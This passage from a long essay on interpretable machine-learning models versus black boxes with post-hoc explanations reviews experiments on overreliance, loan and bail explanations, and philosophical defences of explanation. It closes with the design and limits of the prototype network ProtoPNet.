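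The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the model's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The model was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those cancels a loss of about five points on the other eight. In a hospital, where a doctor may do far more harm by accepting a wrong answer than by doubting a right one, the loss would outweigh the gain.

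On the book reviews, by contrast, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong, perhaps because people could easily see its mistakes. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports something similar for people without medical training who read radiology reports. When both they and the model had been wrong, the explanation of the wrong prediction led them to the right answer, so a poor explanation can reveal a bad prediction. But some favourable results come from studies that could not have detected overreliance. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* acknowledges that its participants received only correct advice.

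### Pooled results and the role of feedback

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (2026), a meta-analysis with 4,589 participants, found results consistent with these trials. People did better with explained advice than with no advice, but little better than with advice alone. Studies at higher risk of bias reported larger gains, and the type of explanation made no significant difference.

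Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people and models together did worse than the better of the two alone. When people alone were better than the model, the combination did better than either. Explanations made no detectable difference to combined performance.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, argue that this conclusion is too pessimistic because most of the experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical participant judged 30 cases in one session and never found out which answers were correct. Berger and colleagues reanalysed the same results, comparing the human–AI combination with the better of the two alone. With explanations but no feedback, the combination was 0.31 standard deviations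 behind, and the interval excluded zero. With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30 ahead, but this estimate comes from 24 results and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48.

None of the experiments randomly assigned feedback, so other differences between the studies could account for this, as Berger and colleagues acknowledge. The effect may also come from feedback alone. Bansal's participants learned the correct answer after every case and achieved complementary performance whether or not they saw an explanation. High-stakes decisions also seldom offer this kind of feedback. A lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid, and a parole board may wait years to learn whether the people it releases reoffend.

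### Clear models and large mistakes

Readable models have had fewer tests of this kind. The most thorough, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), reports four experiments in which 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of flats in New York with help from a linear model. The model used either two facts about each flat, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight, and people saw either its weights or a black box. Everybody saw all eight facts about each flat, and the two models gave the same prediction for almost every flat, so only the presentation differed.

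In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the clear two-input model were best at guessing what it would predict, and those who saw all eight weights of the larger model were worst. But people who saw the clear two-input model did not follow it more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box, although the experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. Following the model would have helped, since it was more accurate on ordinary flats than the people who adjusted its predictions.

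The last flat was chosen so that the model would overprice it. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its predicted price. People who could see the model's weights stayed closer to this inflated prediction than people who saw a black box. The result was the same in the second experiment, which used prices a tenth as high to match typical American ones.

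Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the weights distracted people from the flat's odd layout. In the third experiment, people priced every flat themselves before they saw any model, and the disadvantage of the clear models disappeared. The fourth experiment tested the suspicion directly by telling some people that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Those people corrected the prediction about equally whether their model was clear or black-box. Among people who didn't get the message, those with clear models again corrected it less.

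This undermines only part of the claim that readability lets people catch mistakes. The researchers found the flaw by reading the weights, which showed that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and they chose flats that exploited this. They say this would have been harder with a black box. Doctors found the asthma effect in the pneumonia model in the same way, by studying the model before anyone used it. People pricing one flat after another did not make the connection, even with the weight for bathrooms on the screen. A readable model therefore seems to help people check and correct it, but to help much less when they are using it, unless something else draws their attention to the unusual case.

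The experiments have clear limits because the participants were laypeople who were paid a flat fee and had nothing at stake, and the model was a regression with large dollar weights. A nurse who has used the same five-item point score for years may notice much more than these participants did.

Readable models also differ in how easy they are to use. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), 340 people tried to predict an AI's judgements of wine quality and of whether mushrooms were edible, using a list of weights, a set of rules from a decision tree, or both. The rules were harder to recall than to read, and people who had them predicted the AI's judgements significantly less accurately.

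### Facts outside the data

Rudin's fourth premise is about decisions that need information beyond the score. A judge may know, for example, that the circumstances of a crime were far worse than the charge suggests. In her 2019 article, Rudin writes that COMPAS does not consider the seriousness of the current crime, and that many judges may not know this.

A readable model would show the judge that it leaves out a fact, but she would still have to decide how much that fact should change the risk. The arrest score in Rudin's article gives a 22-year-old with three prior arrests 2 points and a risk of 73.1%. Suppose the judge learns that he has just started a steady job, which the score leaves out. She can compare the job with the factors in the score, decide that it counts for about as much as being 40 or over, subtract a point, and get a risk of 50%. A black box would give her no point values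 for comparison. Her adjustment improves the decision only if the job really lowers the risk by about that much.

People may not make such adjustments well. The experts in Dawes's studies combined information badly, and the people pricing flats made the model's ordinary predictions worse on average when they changed them.

The flat experiments come closest to testing Rudin's point. The two-input model ignored six facts that people could see, including the number of bedrooms, which should have lowered the price of the flat with three bathrooms. People who saw the model's weights used those facts no better than people with a black box, and on that flat they used them worse. But the instructions told everyone how many inputs the model used, so nobody was in the position of the judge who wrongly assumes that COMPAS includes the crime. The six facts also added almost nothing to the model's accuracy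 on ordinary flats, so people had little to gain from using them there.

A direct test would randomly assign judges or doctors to a score alone, an explained black box or a readable model, give them a relevant fact the model lacks, and compare their adjusted predictions with the actual outcomes. None of the experiments above did this. Jabbour's clinicians and the neurosurgeons never worked with a readable model, so their results are evidence against explanations as a safeguard for experts but do not show that a readable model would have protected them better.

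### What borrowers and auditors need

A refused borrower needs to know why the model refused her and what she could change. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) compared explanations of a refusal among 400 French adults, with quotas for age and sex. Each imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan of €1,500. One group got no explanation, and another got a point score with all its points. The other two got a neural network's decision, one with Shapley credits, as in SHAP, and the other with two counterfactuals. The point score and the neural network both had an AUC of about 0.8. Participants answered two factual questions on each of three topics, so the highest possible average per topic is 2.

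| What participants saw | Which facts helped or hurt | How to change the application | How other changes would affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1.06 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| Point score | 1.36 | 1.36 | 1.22 |
| Neural network with Shapley credits | 1.52 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| Neural network with counterfactuals | 1.16 | 1.05 | 0.56 |

People shown Shapley credits were best at judging how much each fact counted, which is what the credits measure. The credits were almost useless for working out what to change, yet people who saw them felt more able to change their application than people given no explanation (4.46 against 3.97 on a seven-point scale). Counterfactuals helped people judge changes to the two facts they mentioned, but made them worse at judging other changes than people given no explanation. John-Mathews thinks the counterfactuals drew attention away from everything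 else, which a lender could exploit.

The point score did best on two of the three topics, but the test suited it. The score had only six inputs, and the questions were about a formula that this group could read. Some correct answers also defied common sense. For example, the right way to improve the application was to ask for €3,500 instead of €1,500. A borrower could read that off the points, but she might reasonably question whether a lender should use such a model. The results, which John-Mathews calls preliminary, concern understanding of a single refusal. They are good evidence that laypeople can use a short point score to understand their own result.

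An auditor has to decide whether an organisation should use a model. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a bail model that used race and gender, and three rule-based explanations that matched at least 97% of its predictions. They showed each of 41 law students, all of whom knew something about bail, either the model itself or one of the explanations, then asked whether the student would trust the model enough to deploy it.

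| What students saw | Race and gender visible | Past jail terms and missed court dates visible | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Yes | No | 9.1% |
| Explanation 1 | No | No | 70% |
| Explanation 2 | Yes | Yes | 10% |
| Explanation 3 | No | Yes | 88% |

Only about ten students saw each version, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but a gap as wide as 9.1% to 88% is unlikely to be due to chance. The explanations that left out race gave students no sign that the model used it, and a high fidelity figure would have reassured them. Showing them the model itself solved the problem because it contained the word "race". Discrimination through postcodes would have been harder to spot, even in a readable model.

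Lakkaraju and Bastani also let six other students question the same model through an interactive tool, which could organise its explanations by race or gender on request. Only one of the six would have trusted the model. The group was very small, but the result suggests that post-hoc explanations can be of some use to an auditor if she, rather than the model's owner, chooses what they are about.

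## The defence of post-hoc explanation

Post-hoc explanations can be wrong, unstable or deliberately misleading, and in most experiments people decided little better with them than with the model's advice alone. Some philosophers and computer scientists still defend using black boxes with post-hoc explanations in hospitals, banks and courts. Others argue that a reliable black box doesn't need an explanation. Many of them argue against Rudin by name, although her suggestion for regulators would bar a black box only where an interpretable model performs equally well.

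### Approximate explanations in the clinic

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate what a black box does. They argue that doctors can benefit from them anyway:

1. People rely on explanations from human experts, although these often don't match the process by which the experts reached their judgements.
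2. An approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how the model's output would change, make her decisions more accurate, and help her justify them.
3. Explanations can make doctors overconfident and can be biased, but human explanations have the same faults, and hospitals can reduce the risks.
4. Therefore post-hoc explanations are worth using, though they don't solve the whole problem of opacity.

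Most of the argument depends on the second premise, which makes three claims. The first is about what Hatherley and colleagues call functional understanding, which means knowing what a system does without knowing how, as most drivers understand their brakes. They cite a 2021 experiment by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which explanations helped people predict how changing the inputs would affect the output. John-Mathews's loan study shows that the benefit depends on the type of explanation, since Shapley credits hardly helped people work out what to change.

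For the claim about accuracy, Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Julian Senoner and others. Radiologists who saw saliency maps with a model's advice were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than those who saw the advice alone. This shows that explanations can help experts on a realistic task. But many other studies found little or no benefit, and Hatherley and colleagues say that more research should establish when explanations help.

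The claim about justification is the weakest. Hatherley and colleagues suggest combining a heat map with an "institutional explanation", which tells the doctor who designed the system, what they did to prevent bias, and where it is known to fail. A doctor who knew all this would have good grounds for relying on the system, but she would have nearly all of them without the heat map. One of the paper's own examples also counts against the claim. A manager turns down an improvement to the company's equipment and blames the budget, but his real worry is his own role. Lack of money is a good reason to refuse, but if the company finds the money, he will still say no. A borrower is in the same position if she pays off her debts because an inaccurate explanation gave them as the reason for her rejection.

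To prevent overconfidence, Hatherley and colleagues suggest making doctors record their own judgement, or wait 30 seconds, before they see the model's advice. This is sensible, and it would work just as well with a readable model. When people in the New York flat experiments priced each flat before seeing any model, those with clear models no longer did worse than those with black boxes.

Hatherley (2025) is less hopeful in *Data over dialogue*. He writes that post-hoc methods can't currently overcome both opacity and the trade-off with accuracy, and that some explanations may influence doctors in ways that make a system less useful. The two papers are consistent, since a tool can be worth having without solving the problem, but together they make a modest case for post-hoc explanation.

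### Explanations as idealised models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, goes further and argues that an inexact explanation can give people genuine understanding of a black box. He first restates the view of Rudin and other critics in what he considers its best form:

1. An explanation computes a different function from the black box.
2. It sometimes makes different predictions from the black box.
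3. An explanation with both of these faults probably doesn't give people much understanding.
4. Therefore post-hoc explanations don't give people much understanding.

Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because scientists learn a great deal from models that have both faults. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. It falsely assumes that the molecules take up no space and don't attract each other. For a mole of carbon dioxide at 27 °C in a 25-litre container, the law still gives a pressure within 0.5% of that given by the more accurate van der Waals equation. In a one-litre container it gives 24.9 bar instead of 22.4, which is 11% too high. Students who learn the law understand gases better, even though it is never exactly right.

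Simplifications of this kind are called idealisations, and Fleisher looks for three signs that distinguish them from mistakes. They make the model simple enough to follow. They show what doesn't matter by setting it to zero, as the gas law does with attraction between molecules. They also isolate one pattern from many. For example, a biological model of why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually, so that nothing obscures the long-term benefit of sharing. Fleisher argues that LIME's simplifications show all three signs. LIME fits a short linear formula, gives most inputs a weight of zero, and considers only small changes to one case, the kind a borrower is most likely to be able to make.

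These signs aren't enough by themselves, because a bad model can have them too. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, agrees that science doesn't demand strict truth, so Rudin's point that explanations "must be wrong" doesn't settle the matter. But some idealisations fail, and *SIDEs* gives the example of the Dutch health institute RIVM's 2021 model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. It therefore overestimated farms' share of the pollution, and the assumption was later dropped.

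The 5 km limit simplified the Dutch model by setting part of the pollution to zero, just as LIME sets minor inputs to zero. It failed because the omitted pollution affected the answer to the question people were asking, which was who was to blame. Explanations of black boxes can be tested the same way, by checking whether their simplifications change the answer to the question being asked. The stand-in model described earlier reproduced every score, but it gave weight to group membership when the black box used only age. It is therefore a good idealisation for predicting scores but a deceptive one for finding out whether the black box uses group membership.

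An explanation therefore needs a check that its simplifications haven't changed the answer to the user's question. Chemists can measure a gas to find out where the law breaks down. The owner of a black box can do something similar by running it on altered cases, but a refused borrower or a patient can't. Fleisher also sets a stricter standard for the reasons a lender owes someone it refuses. If the lender says her income was too low, her income must have driven the decision.

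Fleisher claims only that there is no objection in principle to post-hoc explanation. He admits that successful uses may currently be rare, because explanation methods often disagree and dishonest developers can fool them. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) argues the opposing case but accepts that post-hoc methods can succeed. It says that nothing guarantees their success, because ordinary training rewards a model only for its predictions. It also says that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary when many models fit the data equally well. This problem affects readable models too, as the FICO loan records showed.

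The comparison with science also fails for a more basic reason. A chemist has to idealise because she can't replace carbon dioxide with a gas that obeys the law exactly, whereas a lender built or bought its black box and can often replace it with a formula that needs no idealisation.

### Tested reliability instead of insight

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 that doctors can rely on black boxes without understanding them. He compares them to drugs:

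1. Doctors are right to prescribe treatments that work even when nobody knows why. They gave patients aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood its mechanism, and after half a century of using lithium to stabilise mood, they still aren't sure how it works.
2. Careful testing is better evidence than a plausible theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until a series of trials showed that this was false.
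3. Researchers can test the accuracy of a black box, just as they test a drug.
4. Therefore doctors may rely on a black box for the tasks on which it has passed its tests, and a general rule in favour of simpler but less accurate models would harm patients.

London calls such a rule a "lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the lost accuracy. His argument defends black boxes but gives little support to post-hoc explanations, because it implies they are unnecessary.

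London also reads the pneumonia study differently from those who cite it in favour of readable models. He argues that the low predicted risk for patients with asthma was correct under current care. The mistake would have been to use a prediction of who dies under current care to decide who needs care. He adds that readable models are also dangerous, because people who can see an association may assume it is causal.

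London is right about the mistake, but the researchers found it by reading a model, and accuracy tests on past records would have missed it. He also recommends trials that compare a system with standard care and measure patient outcomes. Such a trial would probably have exposed the mistake too, but only after doctors had sent some patients with asthma home.

An algorithm can also become less reliable over time. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, point out that aspirin works the same way every year, while many algorithms change as they receive new data, and the world around them changes too. They imagine an algorithm that correctly rates cancers as more serious in patients from a postcode with a toxic factory. Five years later the factory has closed, but the algorithm still rates these patients' cancers as more serious, so surgeons remove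 tumours that would never have done any harm. This overtreatment is hard to notice because the patients recover, and Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal it.

A readable model would make the same error if it included the postcode, but local doctors might notice because they would see the postcode in the formula and know about the factory. They would be less likely to catch an error caused by a change that nobody knew about. Both kinds of model need London's remedy, which is to retest systems regularly and restrict them to the uses for which they have passed.

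Errors in individual cases are harder to address. Suppose a model is right about 97% of patients with common conditions and 77% of those with rare ones, and one patient in ten has a rare condition. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but a doctor can infer very little from that about a patient with a rare condition. Developers can fix this by reporting accuracy for each group. But she cannot learn from group figures that somebody typed this patient's blood pressure wrongly, or that he has a combination of illnesses absent from the model's training data. She can watch how a patient responds to a drug and stop the treatment, but she may not notice a wrong diagnosis until it is too late.

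Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, answer the charge of lethal prejudice by considering how doctors use a model. Doctors may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and a system only helps patients if doctors use it. Suppose a black box would save 100 lives a year if doctors always followed it, and an interpretable model would save 90. If doctors follow the black box 60% of the time and the interpretable model 80% of the time, the black box saves about 60 lives and the interpretable model about 72.

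London could reply that hospitals should correct this preference instead of giving in to it. In *Groundhog Day for Medical Artificial Intelligence*, he complains that professionals routinely overrate their own judgement and undervalue statistical methods. The evidence supports him on that point, but much of it, including Dawes's work, compares professional judgement with simple formulas. It is a good reason to trust a tested formula over a doctor's intuition, but not to prefer a black box to a point score.

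### Justified belief without transparency

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, ground the reliability argument in the theory of knowledge. Their view, computational reliabilism, has two main premises: a person is justified in believing the result of a reliable process even if she can't follow the process, and people can establish that an algorithm is reliable from evidence outside it. So doctors can be justified in believing a black box's diagnosis. Durán later listed three kinds of evidence, which *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises as sound design and maintenance of the software; expert assessment and the use of established scientific theory; and acceptance by the scientific community.

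Durán and Jongsma also argue that explanations can't do this job. Suppose a second program produces a heat map to show how a skin-cancer classifier works. However appealing the picture, the doctor has no reason to believe it represents the classifier unless she can see how the second program works. If she needs a third program for that, the same problem arises again. This is a serious objection to post-hoc explanation, and close to Rudin's own. It does not apply to a readable model, which needs no second program. A doctor who adds up the CHADS2 points, for example, follows the whole calculation herself.

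Durán and Jongsma don't claim that justified belief is enough for action. A doctor may be justified in believing that a patient has cancer without being justified in giving chemotherapy, which also depends on what the patient wants. Véliz and colleagues reply that medical algorithms blur this distinction. A system that recommends chemotherapy may have a built-in judgement about how much pain a longer life is worth, and neither the doctor nor the patient can find it in a black box. They add that people tend to trust algorithms too much, so even a model that deserves some trust may get more than it should.

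*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) agrees with London that finding out which kinds of cases a tool gets wrong requires measurement. It then applies the point to chatbots that write out their reasoning before answering. Doctors who take this text for the real reasons for the answer may believe that they understand the tool and pay less attention to the patient.

### The comparison with human judgement

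Doctors and judges are opaque too. In 2019 the philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues asked whether people hold algorithms to a double standard. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People often can't say what caused their own decisions, and the reasons they give afterwards may not be the real ones.
2. Courts and hospitals accept such reasons, which refer to beliefs and goals and not to processes in the brain.
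3. Algorithms that support the same decisions shouldn't have to meet a higher standard.
4. Therefore an explanation at the level of ordinary reasons should be enough, and it needn't describe the inside of the model.

Hatherley and colleagues rely on the same comparison when they ask why critics hold post-hoc explanations to a higher standard than they hold experts. Oh adds that an algorithm is in one respect easier to examine than a person, because researchers can inspect its internal states and run it again. For example, they can rerun an algorithm with only the defendant's race changed, which they cannot do with a judge.

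One reply is that people can answer questions. A parole board member who refuses a prisoner can hear that one of the facts is wrong and change her mind. Glenn Rodríguez had no such chance with his COMPAS score. Giving reasons also constrains a person's later decisions. A judge who says she refused bail because of two missed court dates will have to explain herself if she grants it to the next defendant with the same record. LIME's list of influential words doesn't constrain the model's later predictions.

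Another reply is that people can be held responsible. An appeal court can overturn a judge's decision, and a patient can sue a doctor. A patient can also sue a hospital that uses a black box, but a doctor who has to answer for a decision can explain only the parts of it that she understands. A score used throughout a state also repeats its error in every courtroom, while a judge's strange habit affects only the people who come before her.

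These replies are strongest against systems that decide alone. If a doctor makes the final decision, the patient can still question the doctor. A 2025 review of the published arguments about explainability in medicine, led by Justin Blackman, found the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that nobody can explain.

### What counts as interpretable

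In 2016 the computer scientist Zachary Lipton criticised the idea of interpretability itself, pointing out that people use the word for several different things. It may mean that a person can work through the whole model in a reasonable time, that each part of the model has a meaning, or that people understand how the learning algorithm works. A model can have one of these properties and lack the others.

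Lipton argues that "interpretability" has no single meaning, and that the usual ranking of linear models and decision trees above neural networks fails on some of its meanings. A linear model with 10,000 inputs has 10,000 weights, too many for anyone to work through. A neural network with five inputs and one layer of three units has only 22 weights and constants, so a person could do the whole calculation on paper. Lipton concludes that linear models and decision trees aren't interpretable just because of the kind of model they are. He adds that linear models often need heavily processed inputs to match a neural network, and these can be harder to understand than the raw data.

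Later writers haven't agreed on what interpretability means. Speith and colleagues (2024) write that it is still unclear what it means to understand an AI system. Zerilli (2022) treats interpretability as a property of explanations, whereas Rudin treats it as a property of models. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) quotes a warning from Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg that calling a method inherently interpretable is only a claim, which needs to be verified.

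Rudin can accept most of this, since she already lets the meaning of interpretability depend on the domain and limits the size of her models as well as their form. CHADS2 is readable and a network with millions of weights is not, whatever people decide about the cases in between. But the argument does require an organisation that uses an interpretable model to say in advance what its staff must be able to do with it, such as work out a score by hand in a minute, and then check that they can. Showing people a model's weights isn't enough, as the flat-price experiments found.

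The philosopher Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is an indirect way to reach three goals: giving doctors good grounds for accepting an output, detecting discrimination, and settling disagreements between the model and a doctor's own judgement. If organisations can reach each of these goals more directly, they don't need interpretability for its own sake. They can test accuracy on new patients to justify relying on the model and compare error rates between groups to find discrimination. They can resolve disagreements as doctors do with a colleague, by ordering another test or looking at each side's record on similar cases.

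Direct tests are often better evidence than inspecting a model, especially of discrimination through postcodes. But a test covers only what somebody thought to check, and the pneumonia researchers found the asthma effect without looking for it.

Krishnan's argument is weakest when a doctor and a black-box model disagree, because the doctor can't see which facts the model has taken into account. She can order another test, but she still won't know whether they disagreed because she overlooked a fact or because the model lacked one.

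### When replacing the model isn't an option

Some people have to explain a model that they can't replace. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* notes that post-hoc methods are valuable in legal proceedings, where someone may have to explain a model retroactively. If a bank used a black box to refuse a customer in 2023 and she sues, the court needs to know what that model did. An interpretable model that the bank adopted in 2025 wouldn't explain the refusal. Journalists, auditors and regulators are in a similar position when they investigate a company's system, and ProPublica had to approximate COMPAS.

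This argument assumes that the investigator can't change the model and that probing it reveals more than doing nothing. The conclusion follows easily from these premises, but it doesn't justify a company's choice of an opaque model or make an approximation reliable, as the dispute over ProPublica's stand-in model showed.

Scientific discovery is the other case, and Oh makes the fullest argument for it. He distinguishes between understanding a model and understanding the phenomenon it predicts. Rudin is concerned about the gap between the explanation and the model, but a scientist cares about the gap between the explanation and nature, which she can measure directly. Suppose a model gives the right yes-or-no answer in 90% of cases, and a stand-in used to explain it agrees with it in 90%. The stand-in could be right about nature in anything from 80% to 100% of cases, depending on whether the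 two disagree where the model is right or where it is wrong. The two 90% figures are not enough to tell which, so the scientist has to test the stand-in against new observations.

Oh therefore sets two conditions. Users should check explanations against expert knowledge and experiment before believing them, which he calls mediated understanding. They should also state where the approximation holds and where it doesn't, which he calls bounded factivity.

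His example is a 2024 study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues, who trained networks on stained images of pancreas tissue. The explanations suggested that the best network relied more on nerve structures and two other cell types than on beta cells, which make insulin and are central to most accounts of the disease. They also highlighted fat cells. The researchers then measured the distances between fat cells and islets, the clusters of hormone-producing cells. After allowing for age, sex and body mass index, they found that the islets of people with diabetes were significantly closer to fat cells. Because the finding rests on those measurements, it would hold even if the explanations had misdescribed the network.

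Nobody could have built a point score from these images at the start, because the data did not include the distance to the nearest fat. Researchers can now record that distance and use it in an interpretable model, so post-hoc explanation can supply inputs that such models need.

Oh acknowledges that he relies on a single case study and has no measurable test of when an explanation is good enough. He assumes that researchers have full access to the model, and he deliberately leaves ethical questions aside. A borrower or a defendant can't test an explanation with further experiments before the decision takes effect, so his argument doesn't justify lenders or courts relying on post-hoc explanations.

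### Which defences conflict with Rudin

A defence can contradict one of Rudin's premises without refuting her conclusion. The table shows what each defence would mean for an organisation that faces a high-stakes decision and already has a readable model as accurate as its black box.

| Defence | What it denies | Advice to this organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Approximate explanations help doctors | That inexact explanations are useless | No reason to prefer the black box |
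| Explanations are idealised models | That inexact explanations can't bring understanding | Use the readable model |
| Testing matters more than insight | That readability is worth a loss of accuracy | No accuracy to lose, so little conflict |
| Outside evidence can justify belief | That medicine should exclude black boxes | Either model may be used |
| People are opaque too | That algorithms must explain themselves better than people | No reason to refuse a better explanation |
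| "Interpretable" is unclear | That readable models form a definite class | Check that staff can use the readable model |
| The goals can be met directly | That readability matters for its own sake | Either model may be used |
| Replacement isn't an option | Nothing in her argument | Doesn't apply |

Fleisher defends post-hoc explanation but writes that when a readable model is about as accurate as a black box, there is strong reason to use the one that people can understand more easily. Durán and Jongsma are the most openly opposed to abandoning black boxes for more transparent models, a proposal they call "untenable and undesirable". But their main argument is about programs that explain other programs, so it gives them no reason to reject a readable model such as a point score.

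Krishnan and Rudin disagree only slightly when an interpretable model and a black box are equally accurate. The organisation has to test either model for accuracy and discrimination, and the interpretable one gives it an extra check without adding errors. The two remaining reasons to prefer the black box are that people may mistake a visible association for a cause, and that visible weights can distract them from an unusual case. Training and a warning about unusual cases could reduce both risks.

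The serious disagreement is over cases where the black box is more accurate. In those cases, London's argument counts against the broad advice in Rudin's title, but not against her narrower suggestion for regulators. On credit files, the gap in AUC is often below 0.01, and correcting a few data errors could matter more than that. The case for giving up a black box is weak if it finds clearly more cancers in the hospital that would use it, and still does when the hospital retests it.

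## Neural networks built to be readable

A short formula needs inputs that already mean something, so it can't replace a neural network that works on photographs or text. Rudin accepts this and proposes keeping the network but restricting its form, so that a person can follow at least the last steps of the calculation.

Rudin chooses how to restrict a network by asking how experts explain such judgements to each other. A birdwatcher points to a bird's head and wing and compares them with birds she knows. A radiologist lists findings, such as a narrowed joint. Researchers have built networks that imitate each kind of explanation. In these, an ordinary network turns the pixels into a set of scores, and a much simpler calculation turns the scores into an answer. Rudin claimed in 2019 that designers could build some forms of readability into vision networks without losing accuracy.

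### Networks that compare parts

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, built ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network. They trained it to name the species in photographs of 200 kinds of bird. It works as follows:

1. An ordinary convolutional network turns a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a grid of 7 by 7 cells. Each cell holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers that describes its part of the photograph.
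2. ProtoPNet stores ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all. Each prototype is a list of the same length, copied from one cell of a training photograph, so people can look at the patch it came from.
3. For each prototype, the program measures the squared distance d² to every cell and converts it into a similarity score, log((d² + 1)/(d² + ε)), where ε is a tiny constant. It keeps the highest of the 49 scores.
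4. For each species, it multiplies the similarity scores by weights and adds them up. The species with the highest total wins.

One test photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow has a similarity score of 3.954 with the head of another clay-coloured sparrow and 1.447 with the head of a Brewer's sparrow. These scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.3. In a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scores 6.499 and the wing 4.392 against prototypes of that species. If both prototypes have a weight of 1, they add 10.9 points to the woodpecker's total. A person can read each score alongside a picture of the matching prototype.

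Training has three stages. The program first adjusts the network and the prototypes together, with penalties that pull each photograph towards a prototype of its own species and push it away from those of other species. Next it replaces each prototype with the nearest cell from a training photograph of the same species. Finally it adjusts only the weights, and shrinks those that count against a species when a bird resembles a different one. This keeps the network from relying on reasoning such as "it is a sparrow because it isn't a wren".

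Rudin's objection to post-hoc explanation directly motivated this design. Chen and colleagues write that saliency maps and similar methods don't explain how a network makes its decisions, whereas ProtoPNet uses its comparisons to classify images. They also wanted a network that reasons roughly as ornithologists and radiologists do. The design addresses part of Rudin's complaint about the husky and the flute, because each heat map comes with the training image that the highlighted area resembles.

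Chen and colleagues built ProtoPNet on six standard networks and compared each version with the plain network. The table gives the share of test birds that each identified correctly.

| Base network | Plain network | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% | −3.5 |
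| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% | −2.1 |

ProtoPNet made the weakest networks more accurate and the strongest ones less accurate. On ResNet-152, the error rate rose by nearly a fifth, from 18.5% to 22.0%. The best plain network in the table reached 82.3% accuracy, and the best readable one reached 80.2%.

Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised the accuracy to 84.8%, about as good as some of the best networks of the time. But the combined model has up to 6,000 prototypes, and the fair comparison would be with three plain networks combined. Chen and colleagues had also cropped these photographs to the bird. On full photographs, single ProtoPNets got 72.7% to 75.7% and a combination of three got 80.8%, while the best black-box model in their comparison got 86.5%.

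### Similar to the network, different to people

*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such networks, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet inherently interpretable. Its last layer is a simple weighted sum, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. The design guarantees the first two, but researchers have to test whether the prototypes mean the same thing to a person as they do in the calculation.

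In 2021 Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that image patches a prototype network scores as similar need not look alike to a person. The network compares patches as lists of numbers, and two patches that look alike to a person can have very different lists. When the researchers altered bird photographs too slightly for people to notice, the similarity scores changed so much that a prototype of one body part matched a quite different part of the bird. Ordinary JPEG compression, which people barely notice, could also make the network's explanations misleading. Deliberately altered photographs are rare in practice, but hospitals compress and convert images all the time.

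Even when ProtoPNet sensibly matches a head in an image to a prototype of a head, the pair of pictures doesn't show whether colour, shape or texture produced the score. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) presents a method for finding out. Analysts apply it after training, so it is a post-hoc explanation of a network that Rudin's group designed to make such explanations unnecessary.

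The marked location is also approximate. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) describes how the layers before the prototypes usually come from a standard pretrained network such as ResNet. Each layer mixes neighbouring areas, so a cell's numbers can depend on pixels well outside its own patch. ProtoPNet stretches its 7 by 7 grid over the photograph much as Grad-CAM does, and the box it draws around a head may leave out some of the pixels that produced the score.

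*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* separates two meanings of "faithful." An explanation is causally faithful if it correctly describes the numbers in the calculation and how changing them would change the answer. It is semantically faithful if the description people read matches what the numbers stand for. ProtoPNet's design guarantees causal faithfulness but not semantic faithfulness.

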